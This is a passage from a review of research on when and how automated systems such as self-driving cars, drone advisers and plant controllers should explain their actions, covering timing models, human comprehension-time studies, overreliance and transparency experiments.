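| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For events six to 15 seconds away, Bairy and Fränzle find that the best moment to explain is three seconds before the event. For events at least 16 seconds away, they find it best to explain twice, two seconds after the start and again three seconds before the event. They stress that the best moment is neither the earliest nor the latest possible.

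### The missing cost of waiting

The last two columns agree in every row except the one for five seconds. The formula in the last column adds the workload of the explanation to the workload of the seconds after it. The reported workload therefore includes nothing for the seconds the passenger waited before the explanation.

For an event ten seconds away, the car waits seven seconds before it speaks. At the lowest listed cost of waiting, 0.2 a second, that adds 1.4 to the reported cost of 0.6, for a total of 2.0. Explaining at once would cost 1.3. If an explanation is certain to be needed, waiting always raises the total under the listed costs, however far away the event is, because each extra second adds at least 0.2 and saves only 0.1.

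Waiting can be the better choice if the need for an explanation might disappear. Suppose the passenger never looks around, and each second there is a 15 per cent chance that the explanation stops being needed. Waiting seven seconds and then explaining would cost about 1.1 on average, less than 1.3. But then the reported minimum should also be about 1.1, or lower if another plan did better, and it should not match the simple formula.

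Waiting must also carry a penalty. Otherwise, the car could wait ten seconds and explain at the event itself with a workload of 0.3, half the reported minimum. Most likely, the program penalizes waiting when it chooses the moment, but the published figures cover only the workload from the explanation onwards. If so, they don't show how much worse it would be to explain seven seconds before the event, or not at all.

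The three-second lead also depends heavily on the costs. With three seconds left, explaining and staying silent have the same total cost, 0.6, if the passenger never looks around. With less time, silence has the lower cost. If giving an explanation cost 0.6 instead of 0.3, the two totals would be equal at six seconds instead of three. Bairy and Fränzle call their costs "educated guesses" that demonstrate the method and have no empirical basis in psychology. Until someone measures these costs, the three-second lead is not a basis for design advice.

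The method is quick enough to use in a car. The program takes less than a second for events up to 20 seconds away, though its running time grows exponentially after that. Storing intermediate results would remove most of this growth, and an event 20 seconds away has only a few hundred of them.

### Explaining before all the facts are in

A car may have to decide when to explain an action before its sensors can identify the full reason for it. In Bairy and Fränzle (2023), *Optimal Explanation Generation Using Attention Distribution Model*, a car slows for something ahead that could be a cyclist or a deer. Halfway to the event, its sensors can tell which. The car can mention a hazard now and name it later, or wait and give one complete explanation.

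The costs are the same as in the 2024 model, except that the partial explanation costs 0.15 and each following second costs 0.05 until the full explanation is available. For events up to nine seconds away, a single full explanation is best. For events ten or more seconds away, the car should give the partial explanation after two seconds and the full one three seconds before the event.

The reported workloads again leave out the waiting. If waiting counts as 0.2 a second, giving both explanations for an event ten seconds away produces a total workload of 1.5, compared with 2.0 for the full explanation alone. The reduction comes from the five seconds between the two messages. Each of the first three seconds adds 0.05, and each of the other two, when the full explanation is already available, adds 0.1, whereas a second of silence would add 0.2.

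The figure of 0.05 is hard to justify. Bairy and Fränzle point out that a partial explanation may make people search for the missing part, yet their model assumes less workload after a partial explanation than after a complete one. If a passenger who hears "hazard ahead" starts looking for the hazard, the figure should be closer to 0.4, and five seconds at that rate would add more workload than the silence they replace.

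*Optimising Timing of Explanations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bairy, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Oldenburg, develops this work into an algorithm for explanations with several steps and for cars with several passengers. More passengers make timing harder because a spoken message reaches them all at once, when one may be watching the road and another reading.

### A test with coloured coins

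In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025) set out to test the predicted timing on people. Their 17 participants, with a mean age of about 45, played a two-part game on a laptop in a university shop in a city centre.

In the first part, the name of a colour appeared on the screen and participants pressed the arrow key assigned to it, while a shaking arrow pointed in another direction to distract them. Average reaction times ranged from 1.2 seconds for the up arrow to 3.16 seconds for the down arrow. In the second part, participants steered a figure between three lanes to collect coins. A colour word appeared for two seconds, and they then had nine seconds to collect coins of that colour before the next word. The mean reaction time was 2.58 seconds.

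Bairy and colleagues conclude that this closely matches the three-second window and validates it. The support is weak, partly because the messages were instructions rather than explanations. "Red" tells a player which coins to collect but not why. Bairy and colleagues chose such short messages to find the minimum time people need, and they acknowledge that the results reveal little about richer ones.

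The experiment also didn't vary the lead time, since every word appeared at the start of its round. To find out whether three seconds is best, researchers would have to give the same explanation at different times, such as one, three, five and seven seconds before an event, give another group no explanation, and compare the workload. Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX only once, after the whole game, so the ratings can't show whether one moment was less demanding than another.

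Even a perfect match between the two numbers would prove little, because they measure different things. The model's three seconds come from balancing the costs of listening and searching, and the model does not include the time a person takes to understand a message. The 2.58 seconds is an average reaction time, which may include waiting for a coin of the right colour to come within reach. A three-second lead could still be too short for players slower than the average.

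The p-values that Bairy and colleagues report for the workload ratings are inconsistent. They report a correlation of 0.39 between mental demand and performance as significant (p = 0.017), but one of 0.47 between effort and frustration as only marginal (p = 0.094). Both correlations come from the same 17 people and the same test, so the larger one should have the smaller p-value.

### People whose capacity changes

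The green-light model describes one passenger with fixed costs, but how much a person can take in depends on what else is going on. Rakow, Hajnorouzi and Bairy (2023), in *What to tell when?*, use three examples of a car that slows down. If a deer jumps out, there is almost no time to explain. On a bumpy road the driver takes to work every day, the driver already knows why the car is slowing down. When a carnival procession blocks the way and excited children are in the car, the driver has little attention to spare, so the level of detail matters more.

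One proposal is to treat explanation as a game in which the system chooses what information to give and when, and a model of the human responds. The simulated person accepts as much information as they can in their current mode. A tired person accepts less per minute, and someone with seven facts in mind won't easily remember five more. Boredom, emotion and the information itself can change the mode. A program would then search for a way of informing the person that lets them reach their goals, the first of which is safety.

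This would let designers compare systems before building them, but Rakow and colleagues describe a plan and report no results. They also expect the models of the human to conflict at times, for example when one predicts a high workload and another a good mood. The designer would then have to decide which to believe.

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) carried out part of such a plan for a car following another on a single-lane road. They started with a simulated driver built in ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that works in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. A learning program tested how this driver responded to different gaps and reduced its behaviour to a model with 13 states. A second program looked for a control strategy that would prevent a collision whatever this simplified driver did.

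The strategy it found does nothing when the gap is safe, gives the driver a hint to check the gap when the risk is low, and brakes when the risk is high. The guarantee holds only for drivers who behave like the simplified model, and no human took part. The goals limit unnecessary braking but don't penalize hints, even if the driver gets one every few seconds. Bairy and Fränzle set out to include that kind of penalty.

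The value of advance notice also depends on who receives it. Li and colleagues (2021) studied advance notice using the example of a team of people and robots delivering goods. Their model determines when to send a notice and in what form, and accounts for the operator's level of training and the possibility that the operator ignores the notice.

Advance notice can achieve less under a deadline if the operator might ignore it. If an operator ignores three notices in ten and has no time to read once the task begins, the operator will still be too late in those three cases.

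### Explaining when the advice changes

People who work with drones often need an explanation when the drones change their advice. In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues use a game in which a player searches a maze for buried treasure while drones scan it and keep updating a recommended path. A sudden change in the path can look like a mistake, and a player who doesn't understand the change may ignore it.

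Like the explain-or-not rule, their system compares an explanation's value with its cost. Here, the value comes from two differences between the new advice and what the player probably expects, which the system assumes is the last advice the player received. One is the difference in expected reward. The other is a count of the squares on only one of the two paths, with more weight for squares close to the player. If the discount were 0.9 per square, to take an invented figure, a difference one square away would count as 0.9 and a difference ten squares away as 0.35. The researchers tuned the weights and the cost for the game.

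This value measures how surprising the advice is, not how much an explanation would improve the player's decision. If a player follows all advice anyway, an explanation would have no value under Horvitz and Barry's measure but could still have a high value under this one.

To test the timing, Luebbers and colleagues showed ten graduate students in robotics and human–computer interaction videos of the game. The videos paused wherever an explanation could appear, and the students rated from 1 to 5 how useful one would be at that point. When the system explained on all 21 turns, the average rating was 2.34. When it explained on every fourth turn, five times in total, the average was 2.74. Five explanations at moments the system chose averaged 4.16, so the advantage didn't come just from explaining less often. However, the students were watching the game rather than playing it, and they didn't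 rate effort or annoyance.

In a larger online experiment, 91 people played the game themselves. Every group that got explanations got them at the moments the system chose, so the experiment compared kinds of explanation, not their timing. Some players read a sentence comparing the expected results of the old and new paths, such as how many moves each would take to find a treasure. For others, the map showed the old and new probabilities of finding treasure. A control group saw only the recommended path.

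| Explanation | Time per move | Time per move when an explanation was due | Moves that followed the advice | Treasures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected results | 1.35 s | 1.70 s | 83% | 8.9 |
| Probabilities on the map | 2.06 s | 2.93 s | 73% | 7.4 |
| None | 1.90 s | 1.85 s | 71% | 6.3 |

Players without explanations took about half a second longer per move than those who read the expected results. The difference was statistically significant, and it is evidence that leaving out an explanation can slow players down. But when probabilities appeared on the map, players were slower than with no explanation. Part of that delay may come from the display, which switched between old and new probabilities every 1.5 seconds, so players had to wait to compare them.

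Faster moves don't prove that players understood more. Those who read expected results also followed the drones' advice more often, and that advice was good. Luebbers and colleagues warn that such explanations leave little room for critical thought and could make people rely too much on a poor system. Workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups.

### Tests from 2026

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared two rules for when a self-driving car speaks to its passengers. In a virtual-reality simulation, 41 people aged 19 to 30 watched the road or used a phone during six kinds of event. On one set of rides, the car spoke as soon as each event began. On the other, it spoke at once about an approaching emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds before speaking about two other kinds of event, and stayed silent for the remaining three. The researchers fixed these choices in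 advance.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the selective car scored 2.14 for interruption, compared with 3.71 for the car that always spoke. It also scored lower for usefulness, at 3.71 compared with 4.51, because it sometimes stayed silent. When it said nothing about a pedestrian crossing, for example, usefulness fell from 4.71 to 2.39. Delaying a message reduced usefulness much less. A message about a blocked drop-off point was less interrupting when it came 20 seconds later, and the small drop in its usefulness wasn't statistically significant.

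Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, so the pupil measurements bear on Bairy and Fränzle's assumption that people work harder without an explanation. While passengers watched the road, their pupils widened by an average of 0.16 millimetres during the pedestrian event if the car was silent, and narrowed by 0.06 if it spoke. At a work zone, they widened by 0.26 in silence and 0.17 with a message. These results fit the assumption, but pupils also respond to surprise and interest, and Hamid and colleagues read them only as a sign that passengers still reacted to the events.

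The need for a message also varied among passengers. Those who distrusted self-driving cars before the experiment were less satisfied with silence, and one valued the emergency-vehicle message because it "confirms that the car noticed the event too". The green-light model has no term for this kind of reassurance. The experiment also did not test the model's three-second lead, because the car never spoke before an event began.

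Another experiment, *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), did vary the order of warnings before a takeover, but one of the warnings was a scent, which, like a colour word, gives no reason. Drivers who smelled the scent before hearing the reminder took over in 2.12 seconds on average, compared with 3.18 when scent and sound came together and 3.78 with sound alone. These averages come from only six, eleven and nine drivers, respectively. The driving scenarios also differed between the conditions, so the timing may not be the cause of the difference.

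Ships allow much more notice. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), software that steers a ship around other vessels explains each manoeuvre to a human supervisor before it begins. The software simulates the ship and its surroundings five seconds ahead, plans again from there, and repeats this until the plan departs from the normal course or the predictions become unreliable. The explanation appears as soon as the software predicts a departure. The researchers chose this moment because it was simple to implement, experts favoured it, and supervisors need time to process an explanation before they respond.

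## Measurements of how long people take to understand an explanation

Applying the explain-or-not rule requires an estimate of how long the operator takes to understand the explanation. The 2.58 seconds from the coin game is little help, because it is the time people took to react to a single word. For longer explanations, the most detailed measurements come from a group at Harvard and Google. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports how long people took to check a recommendation against the reasons for it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes repeats of the experiments with more people and more kinds of question.

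### Recipes and medicines for aliens

The tasks were about imaginary aliens so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In the recipe version, participants saw a few facts about an alien and its surroundings, a set of rules about its food preferences, and a recommended meal. They had to decide whether the meal fit the rules. The clinical version had the same logic but used symptoms and drugs so a mistake would feel more serious. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to imitate rules a machine-learning system might produce.

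The researchers varied the length of the rules from two lines to ten, the number of new concepts from one to five, and how often the same condition appeared in different lines. They call a new concept a *cognitive chunk*, a term from the psychology of memory for a group of items that a person treats as one. The letters CIAFBINSA, for example, are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. In the alien tasks, a chunk is a combination of conditions that may come up more than once, such as "coughing or checking the news". The rules either spell out the combination each time or use a separate line to give it a name, such as "windy".

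Suppose an alien is coughing at the weekend and the system recommends fruit and grains. A short explanation in the style of the experiments needs only one rule:

- If weekend and (coughing or checking the news), then fruit and grains.

A long explanation of the same decision names the concept and includes rules that don't apply:

- If coughing or checking the news, then windy.
- If snowing or laughing, then vegetables.
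- If sleepy and raining, then dairy or spices.
- If weekend and windy, then fruit and grains.

The reader of the long version has to find "coughing", remember that it means "windy", and then look for a rule about windy weekends. The two middle lines are irrelevant, but the reader has to check them to know that.

The table shows how many seconds each change added to the response time. The ranges cover the recipe and clinical versions.

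| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 s | 1.0–1.2 s |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | 1.3–1.7 s | 1.6–2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 s | 5.9–6.0 s |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 11.8–15.3 s | 7.9–13.0 s |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.1–2.4 s | 0.9–1.9 s |

In the 2019 experiments, new concepts added about 20 seconds in all to the time people took to understand an explanation, and extra length added about 10. Repeated conditions made no significant difference. The worked example of the rule for deciding whether to explain starts with a benefit of 20, then subtracts 1 for each second and 2 for annoyance. Three new concepts at six seconds each would subtract 18, which together with the annoyance would cancel the whole benefit.

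Estimates of how much time each extra line adds are less consistent. Going from two lines to ten would add 26 to 30 seconds at the 2018 rates but only 8 to 9 seconds at the 2019 rates. The rates differed this much even though largely the same researchers ran both sets of experiments with nearly the same task, so designers should not rely on a fixed number of seconds per line.

Named concepts made people slower, although the researchers had expected them to save time, perhaps partly because each name adds a line. The names were also new to the participants. A plant's controller might report "tank 3 in surge state" instead of "level above 95 per cent and drain pump off". A newcomer has to look up the term, but an operator who uses it every day does not, so the time measured for new concepts may be longer than trained staff would need.

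The task also affected how long people took. Lage and colleagues asked participants to choose a suitable recommendation themselves in some questions, and in others to say whether a recommendation would still hold if one fact changed. Participants took about 9 to 21 seconds longer on the what-if questions and made more mistakes. An operator who suspects a broken sensor has to answer this kind of question, such as whether the controller would still have closed the valve if sensor 2 had read 40 per cent.

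Making explanations longer or more complicated had little effect on accuracy. None of the effects was significant in 2019. In the 2018 clinical version, accuracy fell as the rules got longer but rose with the number of new concepts. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so participants could take as long as they needed. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy was much lower because people preferred to guess before time ran out. Lage and colleagues therefore expect that, with a time limit, the differences in time would become differences in accuracy.

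The general public may take longer than the people timed here. The analysis includes only 367 of the 900 people recruited in 2019, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. It also counts only the time people spent on questions they got right.

### An explanation that added no measurable time

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, found no such delay. Their program used reinforcement learning, meaning it learned by trial and error which actions earn rewards. It controlled a character who had to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a simple video game. The researchers moved, blocked or removed an object so that the character failed or did the job badly. Seventy people watched videos of four such cases and had to work out what had changed.

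Everyone also saw four still images from each video. For 37 of the participants, each image came with a second one showing a scene in which the program would have taken the right action. The second image came from a world model, the program's learned model of how the game changes after each action. An ordinary world model predicts what comes next, but the researchers trained an extra one to work backwards.

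People with these explanations identified the cause 65 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people without them, and rated their workload lower. They averaged 3.55 minutes per scenario, compared with 3.68 without explanations, which isn't a significant difference.

The design of the tasks could account for both results. In the alien tasks, people could only reach the answer by using the rules, so the experiments compared complicated explanations with simple ones, not with having no explanation. In the coffee game, people without an explanation had to search the video for clues. The extra images took time to look at but probably replaced some of that search, just as being told the cause can save an operator from checking the gauges.

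The measurement in the coffee game was also coarse, because it included the time spent watching the video, choosing an answer from two lists and writing down the reasons. The reported averages and standard deviations give a rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of explanations, from 48 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person contributed four measurements. A 20-second delay like the one from new concepts could easily have gone unnoticed, so the data don't support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations added no processing time.

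The average times include wrong answers, and someone who gives up and guesses can finish quickly. Dividing the average time by the share of correct answers gives about 5.5 minutes per correct diagnosis with explanations and 14 without. This comparison is more useful for an operator, who gains nothing from a quick but wrong diagnosis.

### Choosing whether to read

People can also ignore an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat reading one as an effort that people choose to make if it seems worthwhile. People can instead accept the system's advice without checking it, which takes almost no effort, but the advice is sometimes wrong.

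In the experiments, people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In most versions, the explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the advice was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. The five studies had 731 participants in total, some of whom are counted in more than one row of the table.

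| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze (10, 25 or 50 squares across) | 340 | The highlighted path reduced overreliance only in the largest maze |
| Highlighted path or written list of turns | 340 | Overreliance was higher with the written list |
| How obvious the mistake was | 286 | Overreliance fell to zero among 15 people whose path turned blue after crossing a wall |
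| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| Choice between higher pay and an explanation | 76 | People gave up more pay for explanations in harder mazes and for highlighted paths |

In a small maze, finding the exit is about as easy as checking the path given in the explanation, so the explanation saves no effort. In the largest maze, checking is far less work than solving. A written list ("left, up, right") removes that advantage because the reader has to match every word to a square. People who got the list accepted as much wrong advice as people who got no explanation.

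The last study measured the effort in money. Participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with the advice alone, or 50 for doing it with an explanation as well. If they chose the explanation, the next offer for it fell to 25 credits, and if they refused, it rose to 75. After five choices, the difference between 100 and the final offer showed how much pay they would give up for the explanation. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for a written list, which is just under 2 cents a maze. This figure comes from people's choices, unlike the costs in the models, but it can't be converted into a price for an operator's effort in an emergency.

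An explanation that people skip takes little time but doesn't improve their decisions. A designer who measured only response times could mistake it for an efficient one.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident how much people skip when they read explanations. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's prediction, and could then change their answer. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to test attention, and 87 per cent of people missed it. The AI agreed with every participant's first answer in that case, which gave them little reason to read on. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them.

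Times also varied widely with the format of the explanation. Compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long when colours in the data table marked the important facts, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text. All three formats showed how much each fact had influenced the prediction. The results for the chart and the text came from a later round with a different AI, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

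The extra time didn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. Among participants with no experience of AI, the text led 77 per cent to change a wrong answer when the AI was right, but it also led 73 per cent to change a right answer when the AI was wrong.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent reason for any recommendation, but their explanations tend to be long. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) measured how much time such explanations take on a small screen. In a laboratory, 44 people watched 30-second first-person videos, then accepted or dismissed an action, such as opening a playlist, that GPT-4 suggested on a simulated smartwatch.

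A free-text explanation added 4.6 seconds to people's response time. A version with four short items (goal, activity, object and location) added 1.9 seconds, and people found it easier to read. The 4.6 seconds would take up most of a driver's seven-second time budget. One participant said of driving that "it wouldn't be helpful for me to stop and read that explanation". The experiment didn't measure whether people made the right choice, so it can't show whether the extra time led to better choices.

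In another version, the four items appeared automatically only when the system was unsure, and otherwise people had to press a button to see them. This version added 2.7 seconds, so it was no quicker than always showing the items, and 30 participants disliked the extra effort. Hiding an explanation saves reading time, but the person then has to decide whether to open it.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict students' grades or adults' incomes with help from GPT-4o. Some saw only its prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations didn't improve people's accuracy, but they made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong.

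The more persuasive texts also seemed to slow people down, although this result comes from an exploratory analysis. The text appeared word by word, and the timer started only after the full text had appeared. The measurement therefore left out most of the reading time, and the full delay was probably longer. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, but text from newer models also takes time to read.

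More effort can be worthwhile if it helps people find mistakes. In *Graphionale* (2026), 204 people solved puzzles and then saw a language model's reasoning as either text or a diagram of linked steps. The diagrams increased the workload people reported. On hard verbal puzzles, people with diagrams rejected wrong reasoning and gave the correct answer 18 percentage points more often than people with text, even though text was the preferred format. On visual puzzles, they did so 23 points less often, even though they were more satisfied with their format than people with text were.

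### Decisions against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) adapted the alien medicine task to test the effect of time pressure. Participants had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Half saw a clock for the whole session and a timer that allowed 60 seconds for each alien. An AI recommended a medicine and explained the choice by naming a symptom that linked the alien's condition to the medicine. Some participants saw this advice before they decided, some saw it only after giving a first answer, and others had no help.

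The table shows the results for 316 people. The accuracy score gives half credit for a medicine that works but isn't the best. "Bad advice followed" is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted.

| Advice | Timers | Time per alien | Accuracy | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 s | 0.66 | – |
| None | Yes | 44 s | 0.51 | – |
| Before deciding | No | 76 s | 0.77 | 41% |
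| Before deciding | Yes | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79 s | 0.79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were about as fast as people with no advice, and far more accurate. They stayed accurate partly by trusting the AI, which was usually right, but they also accepted more of its bad advice. In a plant where accepting one wrong closure costs ten times as much as overriding a right one, the harm from that bad advice could outweigh the gain in accuracy. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice took 14 seconds longer under time pressure and reduced the share of bad advice they followed from 59 to 44 per cent.

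Every recommendation in the experiment came with an explanation, so the results don't show how long the explanation took to read, or whether hurried people read it. Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Cao and others in which people with less time to revise a first answer usually relied on the AI less. Time pressure may therefore make people stick with whichever answer they saw or thought of first.

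In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the timers switched on and off every five minutes. People who had worked under time pressure kept hurrying after the timers disappeared. Operators who practise for emergencies might likewise read less on a quiet shift, though nobody tested that in this experiment.

### From volunteers to operators

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were members of the public working online for a few dollars, and none of the researchers set out to recruit trained operators. Operators should understand a message faster because they know the plant's terms. But they might spend longer checking it because they have more to lose from a wrong decision. In the maze experiment, players who stood to earn a larger bonus accepted wrong advice less often.

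Most of the tasks had no deadline, and even Swaroop and colleagues' participants could go past the 60 seconds without a penalty. With a real deadline, the slowest readers would matter most. Some people took far longer than others. In the coffee game, for example, people took an average of 3.55 minutes with explanations, and the standard deviation was 2.57 minutes.

The participants also had nothing else to watch, so their response times don't include the delay in noticing a message among other alarms or reflect the consequences of missing a change in another tank while reading the message.

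## Experiments with operators who supervise automated systems

People who supervise machines usually watch several things at once, and often have training that online volunteers lack. Experiments on supervisory control come closer to these conditions than online studies do. In the most common task, an automated adviser proposes a plan for a team of uncrewed vehicles, and the participant accepts it or chooses another. Researchers vary the transparency of the display, which may show only the plan or add reasons, predictions or uncertainties.

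### One recommendation at a time

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), each participant ran eight missions with each of three displays. For every mission, an automated adviser offered a preferred plan and an alternative. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because it didn't account for outside information such as the commander's intentions.

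The most basic display only named the plan. A fuller one added the adviser's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped diagram whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed what information the adviser lacked, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

People performed better with more transparency, and their response time and workload didn't increase. According to Bhaskara, the hit rate (the share of correct advice that people accept) rose from about 76 per cent with the basic display to 87 per cent with reasons. Adding the uncertainty raised it to 89 per cent, but this further increase wasn't reliable. The correct-rejection rate (the share of wrong advice that people turn down) is harder to measure in this design because each person saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so one decision moved their rate by 33 percentage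 points.

In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) gave people a similar task, defending a base with a mixed team of vehicles. The displays again ranged from basic information, through reasons, to reasons with uncertainty. People performed better with the fuller displays and did not report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond. Stowers and colleagues attribute this delay, which they describe as small, to the extra information people had to process.

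Some later papers mistakenly cite this experiment as evidence that transparency takes no extra time. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, for example, lists it with Mercado and colleagues' experiment among studies that found no increase in decision time. In fact, the two experiments had different results for time, though their results for performance agree.

The length of the messages may be part of the reason. Bhaskara describes an earlier version of the Stowers task in which one warning was that the length of a search was unknown to the adviser and assumed to be short. That warning had 19 words, which take nearly five seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Mercado and colleagues' warning about fog had eight words, which would take two seconds. Nobody has tested whether this difference explains the results, and the displays also differed in other ways.

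### When the display replaces checking

People can also check advice themselves, and an explanation may save them the trouble. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured this in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* by giving participants a calculator to verify the adviser's choice of vehicle and reducing their pay each time they used it. Some decisions had more money at stake than others.

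When more was at stake, people used the calculator more often, reported a higher workload and were more likely to reject wrong advice. They also took longer to decide, but only with the less transparent display. People with the more transparent display used the calculator less, but their decisions were no more accurate and their workload was about the same.

Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, and in this experiment it was, because people saved time and money without losing accuracy. In a plant, though, less checking could leave a broken sensor undiscovered.

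The experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* shows in more detail how a display can save work. Each of the 131 students completed 200 missions, 100 with each of two displays, and had at most 25 seconds per mission. They chose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle, each of which had a percentage weight. They also had to adjust the figures for conditions such as rain, but only if these lay on a vehicle's path.

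The plainer display showed the weight the adviser gave each of the three measures. The fuller one also marked which vehicle the adviser rated better on each measure and showed its adjusted scores as bar charts. Symbols above each bar showed which conditions the adviser had factored in. If it had left out rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol was missing, so a participant could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map instead of repeating the whole calculation.

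With the fuller display, people had a higher hit rate, made correct decisions faster and reported slightly less workload. The time saving was significant among people who saw only the advice and the display (p = 0.002), but not among those who also saw a label showing the adviser's confidence (p = 0.08). The difference between these two groups was not significant, so the results don't show that the labels removed the benefit.

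The timings cover only correct decisions. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, so the average leaves out the slowest decisions.

### Agreement with wrong advice

The fuller display didn't change the students' correct-rejection rate, but the researchers report that it made them more biased towards agreeing with the adviser. Both results can be true because of how signal detection theory defines bias.

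The theory separates two abilities that a simple count of right answers mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person tells correct advice from wrong advice. Bias, written c, is how ready the person is to agree whatever the advice. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong advice that the person accepts (1 minus the correct-rejection rate). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A negative c means the person leans towards agreement.

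Suppose, as an invented example, that people accept 80 per cent of correct advice (the hit rate) and 30 per cent of wrong advice (the false-alarm rate). Then d′ is 1.37 (0.84 + 0.52, before rounding) and c is −0.16. If a better display raises the hit rate to 90 per cent and leaves the false-alarm rate at 30 per cent, d′ rises to 1.81 and c moves to −0.38. People are now better at telling good advice from bad and also more inclined to agree. The display has only improved their decisions, because they accept more correct advice and no more wrong advice than before.

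A designer should therefore check the correct-rejection rate before worrying about a reported bias. The rate stayed the same in the 200-mission experiment, but both the rate and sensitivity fell in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, which the same paper cites. In the 2021 experiment, the more transparent display led people to accept wrong advice they would otherwise have rejected.

One possible reason is that people take a detailed account as proof that the advice is right. Another is that they don't read the account closely when they already expect the advice to be right. An experiment by Gegoff and others supports the second explanation. They told participants before each set of missions how reliable the adviser would be. Greater transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability.

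The advisers' high error rate makes it hard to apply the laboratory results to industry. Advice that is wrong in a quarter or more of cases gives people a constant reason to look for errors, but if a valve controller is wrong once in a thousand closures, its operator has little reason to study each explanation and could miss the reading that exposes the mistake. Higher stakes may offset this, since Loft and colleagues' participants rejected more wrong advice when more money depended on it.

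The confidence labels in the 200-mission experiment were meant to show people when to look more closely. Participants learned that "highly confident" meant a 90 per cent chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, people rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and they took longer and reported more workload. Overall, people with the labels did no better than people without them.

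The researchers had expected people who saw a low-confidence label to check the reasoning in the fuller display. If they had, the fuller display would have helped most when confidence was low, but the results show no such pattern. A label such as "somewhat confident" warns operators to be careful but doesn't identify what to check. "Level sensors 1 and 2 disagree" is more useful because it identifies two gauges to check.

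### Reasons during a convoy

In many control rooms, operators have to deal with recommendations while doing other work. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had participants supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Participants also had to answer messages from their commander, ignore messages meant for other units and watch for threats.

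Each person saw one of three kinds of message. The shortest only recommended a change of path. The next also gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The longest added the age of the fog report, such as one hour.

The researchers measured complacency, meaning that an operator goes along with the agent without checking, by counting how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. In an experiment where people had information about their current route but not about the alternative, showing them the agent's reason reduced complacency. Adding the age of the report undid some of this benefit. People who saw it performed worse, and their trust was less in line with the agent's reliability.

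The extra item was only a few words long, so reading time can't be the main problem. It was hard to interpret, because an hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog had cleared or that it had spread, and participants couldn't find out which. Similarly, "inflow estimate updated 40 minutes ago" on the valve controller's screen would give an operator a reason to doubt the advice but no way to tell whether it was still right.

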